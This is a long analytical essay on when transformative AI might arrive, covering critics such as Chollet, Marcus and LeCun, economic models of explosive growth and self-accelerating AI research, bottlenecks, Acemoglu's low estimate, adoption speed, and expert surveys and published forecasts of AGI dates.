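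Dreyfus, Levesque, Marcus and LeCun all argued that a task requires some faculty, such as insight or common sense, that machines lack the faculty, and that machines would therefore fail. Each time, machines either did the task without the faculty or turned out to have enough of it. This second induction is more robust than the first, and it is a reason to distrust the next argument of that form, even about a very different task. Arguments based on a lack of measured progress have done better. Chollet correctly claimed that pre-training alone would not solve his puzzles, but people who inferred from this that the solution was far away were wrong.

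The new ideas needed to overcome past limits took five years for ARC-AGI-1 and 39 years for chess, counting from Simon and Newell's prediction. Both waits are shorter than the time left until the 2080s. But we only know the waiting time for limits that AI has already overcome. Factories have used robot arms since 1961, and no robot can yet cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the average wait across all limits must be longer than the average for those already overcome.

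The three best-known critics have followed these results, and none of them argues that human-level machines are impossible. Chollet has changed his views the most. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted the remark as though it still applied. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". After Astra, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His best reply to the argument from history is that new methods overcame the limits he named, so the history supports patience with research but not reliance on scaling alone. He is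 right, but this does not weaken the case for transformative AI within a lifetime.

In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. He has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs, and he can claim that this has happened. When ARC Prize let Astra write code, Astra built a maze solver, a combat solver and a program to predict the movements of guards. Marcus also argues that developers fix the examples critics publish but not the underlying unreliability, and the gap between test scores and performance in real work supports him. However, his point about symbolic methods weakens the case for a long delay, because models that write their own tools already have much of what he said they lacked.

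LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The record of past predictions counts less against him than against the other two, despite his mistake about the table, because almost every predicted limit that AI has passed concerned text, images or code. A model can describe what happens to a glass on a moving table and still be unable to pick the glass up. Rivière and Denain report one result that partly counts against him. The Toyota Research Institute compared robots that had first learned from broad data with robots trained for a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broadly trained robots did at least as well on nearly all tasks. Broad training, which worked for language, therefore seems to help with physical tasks too. It has not yet made robots reliable, and LeCun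 may be right that this will take a system that learns how the physical world behaves in a way today's models do not.

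## Economic models of growth, automation and self-accelerating research

Premise 5 holds that if AI overcame these limits and could do most of the work that people do, society would change greatly and fast. Economists disagree about this. Some models predict explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, while one widely cited estimate is that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

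### How growth sped up in the past

For most of history, better ideas led to more people. A better plough raised output, and because most families lived near subsistence, the extra food supported a larger population instead of a richer one. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth accelerates in a loop like this because each round adds inventors. The loop broke in rich countries in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Output kept rising but no longer produced more people, and growth settled at a few percent a year.

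AI could restore the loop. If machines can do the work of researchers and other workers, a richer economy can build more of them without waiting the 20 years it takes a person to grow up.

In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy checked whether the historical record looks like such a loop. He took estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted a model in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, with random shocks. In the best fit, the growth rate rose with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by about 46%. Output that follows such a rule becomes infinite on a definite date, 2047 in Roodman's median projection. He didn't expect that to happen, but he concluded that the past looks unstable enough for a boom or a collapse to be as natural a continuation as steady growth.

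The fit is weak evidence about this century. The figures for ancient times are mostly guesses, and growth since about 1970 has been slower than the model predicts. The model also doesn't include AI. It extends a curve produced by population growth, so its forecast can only be right if something else has taken over that role.

Tom Davidson examined that possibility in a 2021 review, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* In the theory he favoured, output depends on labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology. All three used to grow when output grew, and doubling all three more than doubled output, so growth accelerated. Once population stopped responding to output, capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. They would be enough if AI let capital do the work of labour. Davidson also considered the objections that growth of 30%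 a year has no precedent, that research gets harder as a field advances, and that a few tasks that resist automation could hold back the rest of the economy. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

### When research speeds itself up

The theory depends on how many new ideas a given amount of research produces. Economists often use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

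dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

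g = L^λ / A^β

If L stays fixed, growth slows as A rises, provided β is above zero. To keep growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so a society needs more and more researchers. Consistent with this, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The doublings still came at a fairly steady rate because companies hired those researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can even accelerate while each improvement takes more work, if the capacity to do the work grows faster than the amount of work needed.

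Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and that A measures how efficient the software is. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Ignoring constants, the growth rate becomes:

g = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though in reality something would stop the process first. With λ still at 1 and β at 1.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so if the first takes a year, the tenth takes almost five. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, and a small difference in β can determine whether it happens.

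The historical estimates of β may be too high. Ekerdt, in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argues that the most able people went into research first. As the American research sector expanded between 1960 and 2021, the average ability of its researchers fell by an estimated 37 to 53%, which accounts for the same share of the measured decline in research productivity. Adding more AI systems to do research wouldn't lower average ability in this way, because every copy of a program is equally able.

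### How close AI research is to the threshold

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure the feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping with AI research to a runaway explosion, so the paper defines a narrower term. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress in AI would keep speeding up even without more people, chips or other outside inputs. That happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

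- the return to research, which is λ/β in the simple equation
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

In steady growth, β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L, so the first factor, λ/β, is the growth rate of algorithms divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. For the third factor, they estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15%.

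They have almost no direct evidence on how much each point raises productivity. As a rough check, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

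Feedback below the threshold can still matter. At 9% a point the product is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another about 0.56 times as large, which leads to a third, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. A fourfold gain is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa used that figure and standard economic assumptions to argue that researchers are probably more than twice as productive. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would give a product of 0.28 and multiply improvements by about 1.4.

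The conclusion also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know poorly. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year, with everything else unchanged, would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. Patel and Han's figure of 1.6-fold a year would raise the threshold to 36%. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

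The feedback is probably also getting stronger. A model that can run experiments helps researchers far more than earlier models that could only complete text. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is more pessimistic and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records, in which token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew by only 60%. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens. However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of what researchers got from the tokens. Better agents might have helped them choose better experiments or analyse the results more carefully, and a limited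 supply of chips would keep the number down however good the agents were.

METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress doesn't establish that AI research is accelerating itself, because in the equation progress also speeds up when L grows faster for ordinary reasons. Imas and Garicano explain much of the speedup this way. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic spends on staff, experiments and AI agents for research, and no leading company publishes those figures.

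In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Better software helps to improve hardware, higher output pays for more research, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. This result is much more dramatic than that of Cunningham's paper, which Halperin also co-wrote, though the two don't conflict. Cunningham's group measured the feedback while people still do much of the research, but the simulation begins once AI does all the software research. The six-year figure therefore doesn't indicate when the process might start.

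### Millions of AI researchers

Forecasts of an explosion usually assume that a company could run millions of AI researchers at once. In the model behind Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. Alan Chan and colleagues assumed a larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast (λ of about 1.4).

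In a second essay, Naam argues that experiments with groups of AI agents show nothing like this. Extra agents get through many problems faster, but they do much less to help the group solve harder problems. The clearest results for large groups suggest that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same small gain or an even smaller one. If that were true of AI research, the explosion could not sustain itself. Each doubling of A would double the number of agents but raise their output by only a fixed amount, while the work needed for the next doubling would be multiplied, so the work would eventually exceed what the agents could do.

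Naam admits that the data are thin. The argument also applies better to a single hard problem than to a research programme. If 1,000 agents attempt the same puzzle, most repeat one another's work, but a company improving its models has thousands of separate things to try, from faster code to better training data. Naam accepts that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents, but he doubts whether many small improvements add up to the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks an explosion would need.

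The best-known case on the other side is OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had solved a famous open problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 working years. But without a comparison with smaller groups, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the quality of the model. A hundred agents might have solved the problem in a few months, or not at all.

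Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the duration of each round of AI improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, ten generations would take at least ten months, however able the researchers were. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and very disruptive, but it would not be a singularity.

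### Why one slow step matters so much

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them instant. The job still takes an hour, so it goes ten times faster, and no further improvement in those nine hours can help. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 0.9 and s at 10, the gain is only 5.3-fold. If AI did the nine hours of work instantly, the gain would be 10-fold. Automating 99% of the job raises that limit to 100-fold, so it soon matters more how much of the job AI still can't do than how fast it does the rest.

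The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy when its tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is not much use without more of the others. For example, machines and fertiliser made farm workers vastly more productive, but people can eat only so much, so food became a small part of spending and most workers moved to jobs where productivity rose more slowly. If AI made an industry that accounts for 2% of the economy free, and nothing could replace the other 98%, output would rise by only about 2%. *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off* adds that sophisticated products need many inputs that must fit together. More complexity can make a product better, but it also raises the chance that one of the inputs is flawed.

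Experiments may be the slow step in AI research. Only about 10% of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. If researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments, making the other half instant would only double their speed. Cleverer researchers could partly get round this by designing better or smaller experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to try to measure how far thinking can replace computing power. The two were good substitutes under one set of assumptions, but strong complements under another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest models. It is therefore still unclear how far thinking can replace computing power, which is probably the most important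 question for the next few years.

AI may also speed up some kinds of research and not others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples on the low branches. The robot fills baskets quickly at first, but this doesn't show that it can reach the top of the tree. A program that already gets half the possible performance from a chip can only become twice as fast, so agents good at this sort of optimisation could produce a spurt of progress that then stops. Agents might also become excellent at AI research, where a program can often check the result, without becoming much better at running a hospital. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists answer this. They expect automated researchers to soon invent a way to learn from as little data as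 people do, which would let AI pick up everything else. This would work, but it assumes a breakthrough that researchers have wanted for years.

Outside software, much of the delay is physical. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and six of them go to clinical trials, doing everything else instantly would make development less than twice as fast. Benjamin Jones, who is not the Charles Jones of the equation, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a field depends on its share of the research tasks, its productivity at them and the severity of the bottlenecks, so it could be large in software design and small in cancer treatment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise expects the need to manufacture better chips to dampen self-improvement, because nobody can speed up physical work at will.

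Energy and regulation add further delays. An economy that grows 30% a year is almost 14 times larger after a decade, and its energy use would grow as much unless it became more efficient. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the American economic research group EIG expects such barriers to matter even if AI provides many new ideas. Rich countries have already multiplied their number of researchers without getting faster growth.

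None of these bottlenecks has to be permanent. As most of a job becomes cheap, the remaining part becomes more valuable, and companies have more reason to automate it. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticizes a growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on these grounds, because the model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks alike, while in practice inventors would concentrate on the tasks limiting output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is largely about that speed, since the tenth hour might take 30 years to automate even if the nine easy hours take only a few.

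If AI automated most of the economy's work, the remainder would probably include manual work. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic theory, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do everything needed to produce more machines. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not be enough to cause it. Explosive growth therefore seems to require capable robots, or a research boom strong enough to produce them quickly, and robotics is the area where AI has furthest to go.

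### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, produced the best-known low estimate that year. He multiplied three numbers:

- AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy.
- For about 23% of that work, using AI would pay within ten years.
- Where firms used AI, total costs would fall by about 15%. (Labour costs would fall by 27%, and labour makes up a little over half the total.)

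The product is 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.15, or about 0.7%. AI would therefore add that much to productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, and it explains why impressive demonstrations may hardly show up in national statistics. But all three numbers are based on AI from about 2023, and the result is very sensitive to them. If AI could profitably do half of all work at half the total cost, the result would be 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. In the podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?*, Anton Korinek calls the estimate a reasonable description of AI in 2024 that ignored both AI's later improvement and the feedback from AI to AI research.

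Tyler Cowen objects to the method itself. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* quotes him as saying the gains look small because Acemoglu assumed AI would do nothing new. A fixed list of existing tasks leaves out new products and discoveries. An economist who used this method in 1900 to value the electric motor could have estimated the saving on steam engines, but not the value of refrigerators. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a forecast about one generation of AI over one decade. It provides little evidence about the 2050s, and it can't be used to argue against transformative AI because it leaves out any AI that would qualify.

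### How quickly firms change

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from adoption by people and firms. Adoption can be slow even if AI keeps improving, because it depends on how fast organisations, habits and laws can change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They call AI "normal" but think it could eventually matter as much as electricity did.

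So far the data support them. In 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms were using AI, but the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average. Nine in ten said it had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. That productivity gain is far below explosive growth, but it is several times Acemoglu's rate over the same period. The two measures of productivity differ, however, so the comparison is rough.

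AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, so customers evidently find the products valuable. Some of the benefit doesn't appear in any firm's accounts. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want for giving up chatbots, the answers implied that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn.

Young workers may be the first group whose jobs AI has visibly affected. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. It makes sense that beginners would be affected first, because a firm can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. But as Hindustan Times points out, blaming AI means believing that firms began to shed young workers as soon as the first version of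 ChatGPT appeared, when it was far too weak to replace them. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. AI may well explain a growing part of the gap, but the timing suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

These data mostly describe the effects of systems much weaker than those of late 2026, and a survey that looks back three years is bound to miss recent changes. More importantly, the comparison with electricity may not hold for more capable AI. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does could join a firm as it is, learn its procedures and help reorganise it. New firms could also start with AI workers and take customers from slower rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that trust, legal responsibility and experience of the real world still take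 time to build up. This seems right for hospitals and power stations, but less convincing for software, advertising or research inside AI companies.

### Decades or a few years

The future size of the economy depends heavily on its growth rate. The table shows the effect of different growth rates if each continued from 2026.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 55 years (2081) |
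|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (roughly the present rate) | 23 years | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| 6% | 12 years | 1.8 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 times | 189 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 1.8 million times |

The last figure is absurd, so explosive growth would have to end within a decade or two. For it to begin in the next few years, research feedback would have to pass the threshold soon and stay above it, and the improvement would have to spread from software to physical work. Companies would also have to build robots, factories and power stations much faster than anyone does now, and governments and neighbours would have to allow it. Each of these is possible, but the first is uncertain even at the companies where AI helps most, and explosive growth would not happen if any one of them failed.

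Change over several decades can happen without any of this. China's economy grew much faster than 6% a year for 30 years, though it was catching up with richer countries, and the world as a whole would have nobody to copy. If AI kept world growth at 6%, people born today would live to see an economy 25 times its present size. That falls short of Cotra's tenfold acceleration, but the change in how people live and work could still match that of the industrial revolution. AI would eventually have to take over a large share of work, and keep taking on new tasks as the easy gains ran out.

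Slow adoption could still push some of this change beyond a lifetime. Electrifying factories took about 40 years. If AI able to do most jobs arrived in 2040 and spread at that speed, most of the change would come by 2080, but if it arrived in 2055, much of the change would come too late for a young adult of 2026. Under Karnofsky's more lenient definition, a system can qualify as transformative by being able to do most paid work at human cost, even if employers haven't started to use it. Slow adoption would therefore delay the changes people notice more than it would delay transformative AI itself.

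## Surveys of experts and published forecasts

How much of this change today's young adults will see depends heavily on when AI that can do most jobs arrives. Survey organisers have asked thousands of researchers when they expect it, and a few forecasters publish their own dates and any revisions.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

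The surveys cover two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" means the same for every occupation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier rounds. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of each milestone at 50%.

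| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the time experts expected it to take to build machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The latest survey took place in the month OpenAI announced o3, before most of the progress in reasoning models, so the same people would probably give earlier dates today.

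The date in the second column shouldn't be later than the date in the first, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, different participants answer the two questions, so few of them have to notice the conflict. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of "every task" in the abstract but picture specific jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, when asked about occupations.

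Both milestones are more demanding than transformative AI, which under one part of Karnofsky's definition needs to do only jobs that account for more than half of wages. The same researchers would presumably give earlier dates for transformative AI, but AI Impacts didn't ask them about it.

The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 25% and 20%. The average is 45% and the median is 25%, so one confident person can move the result by years if analysts use the average, but hardly at all if they use the median.

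Low response rates are another worry. The 2023 survey reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had a response rate of 15%, and one reader objected that researchers who don't think much about AI's dangers may not have opened it. AI Impacts checked and found that most groups replied at similar rates, but the check could compare only observable traits, such as where people work. The 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. That may make its dates too late, because company researchers tend to expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

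### A broader panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median chance of 80% that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was 2050. The median for superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, was 2047.

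The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Its overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore roughly 40%, and its even-odds date is later than 2050. That is well after the AI Impacts date of 2042, although the panel answered over a year later and its milestone doesn't require robots. The choice of experts and the wording of the question seem to affect forecasts more than a year of news does.

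Company leaders have given much earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Amodei has access to unreleased models that most of the panel can't see, but he also has to raise money from investors.

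The even-odds dates in older surveys are surprisingly close to those in later ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before the success of large language models, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The survey used a looser definition and a smaller sample than later ones, so the match with today's dates may be partly luck, but the even-odds date clearly hasn't moved back by a year for every year that passed.

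### Expecting AGI while doubting scaling

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

The AAAI question is about a method, while the AI Impacts question is about a date and allows any method researchers can invent by then. Someone who thinks that AGI needs a new idea, and that researchers will probably find one within 15 years, would agree with both results.

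Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the website Cybernews put both questions to 103 researchers. About 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% said that it required a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% gave both answers. The poll is too small and informal to measure opinion in the whole field, but it confirms that many researchers hold both views. The AAAI result is therefore good evidence against expecting AGI from scaling alone, but very weak evidence against AGI within a lifetime.

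### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. It combines the forecasts into one and scores forecasters on their accuracy, but nobody bets money. In late July 2026, its combined forecasts on AGI were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with over 1,800 forecasters on each question.

These dates are earlier than the survey dates partly because the milestones are easier. A system could meet both milestones and still be unable to do most jobs. The weaker milestone requires a system to pass a few set tests, including Winograd schemas and a school mathematics exam. The stronger one adds a long conversation with judges who try to identify the machine, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

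Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. His dates have since moved later and then earlier again:

| When he gave the date | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
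| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that a company would prefer to dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the shift since April is larger than it appears from the dates.

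In October 2026 Voss reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The report was wrong about both dates. The 2034 figure had already appeared in press coverage in January, and it referred to superintelligence, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays The Guardian. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained when the scenario came out that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that his median was already 2028. The most likely year often comes well before the median, because AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it. In the Direct Approach forecast, the most likely year was 2029 and the median was 2036. The AI 2027 project complained about this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

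At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's report on Anthropic then contradicted this assumption by implying that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

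Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their forecasts earlier. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

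The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks because most of them start from METR's report or from figures that Anthropic published about itself. Mother Jones reported in November that OpenAI had found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. If Anthropic was partly catching up, as Naam thinks, extending its recent pace would give too early a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complains that people are reacting too strongly to one report after ignoring months of similar evidence.

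A forecast that shifts two years earlier or later within two years can't be precise about the next two years. But every date in the table is before 2030, and the shifts are small compared with the time left until the 2080s.

### Multiplying ten steps

The best-known numerical case for a very low probability came from a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time.

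| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising one | 90% |
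| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The five technical steps alone give about 1%, and the five possible disruptions reduce that to a little over a third of its value.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a long list of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. The method is valid if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. The second condition is hard to meet because people struggle to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. If three steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they all depend on one thing, such as whether AI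 can automate research.

The other objection is that a list of steps leaves out alternative routes. If two independent approaches each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic enough to cover every route, and that they raised some estimates to allow for earlier successes. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories far faster than we do today.

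Their reply works for chips and power but not for the second step. AGI might not have to learn faster than people, because a developer could train one system for years and then make a million copies, which is impossible with a trained person. The 16% for cost is also doubtful, because it assumes the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. One H100 chip supplies about that central figure and rents for a few dollars an hour, so on Carlsmith's estimate the hardware is already cheap enough. Raising the cost step to 90% and dropping the second step would bring the total to about 6%, which is still low but 14 times the original estimate.

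Much of the remaining pessimism comes from the definition. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at the cost of human labor, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems, including robots, already in large-scale use. They also think AGI is likely eventually, and give it a much higher chance after 2043. Their argument therefore gives reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive in the next few years, but not that it will arrive within a lifetime.

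### How accurate forecasts have been

Some short-term forecasts of AI progress can already be checked, unlike those for 2050. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI models' test scores for the middle of 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best model in 2021 scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 13%, and the result was 50%. They also predicted 57% on MMLU, where the model Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

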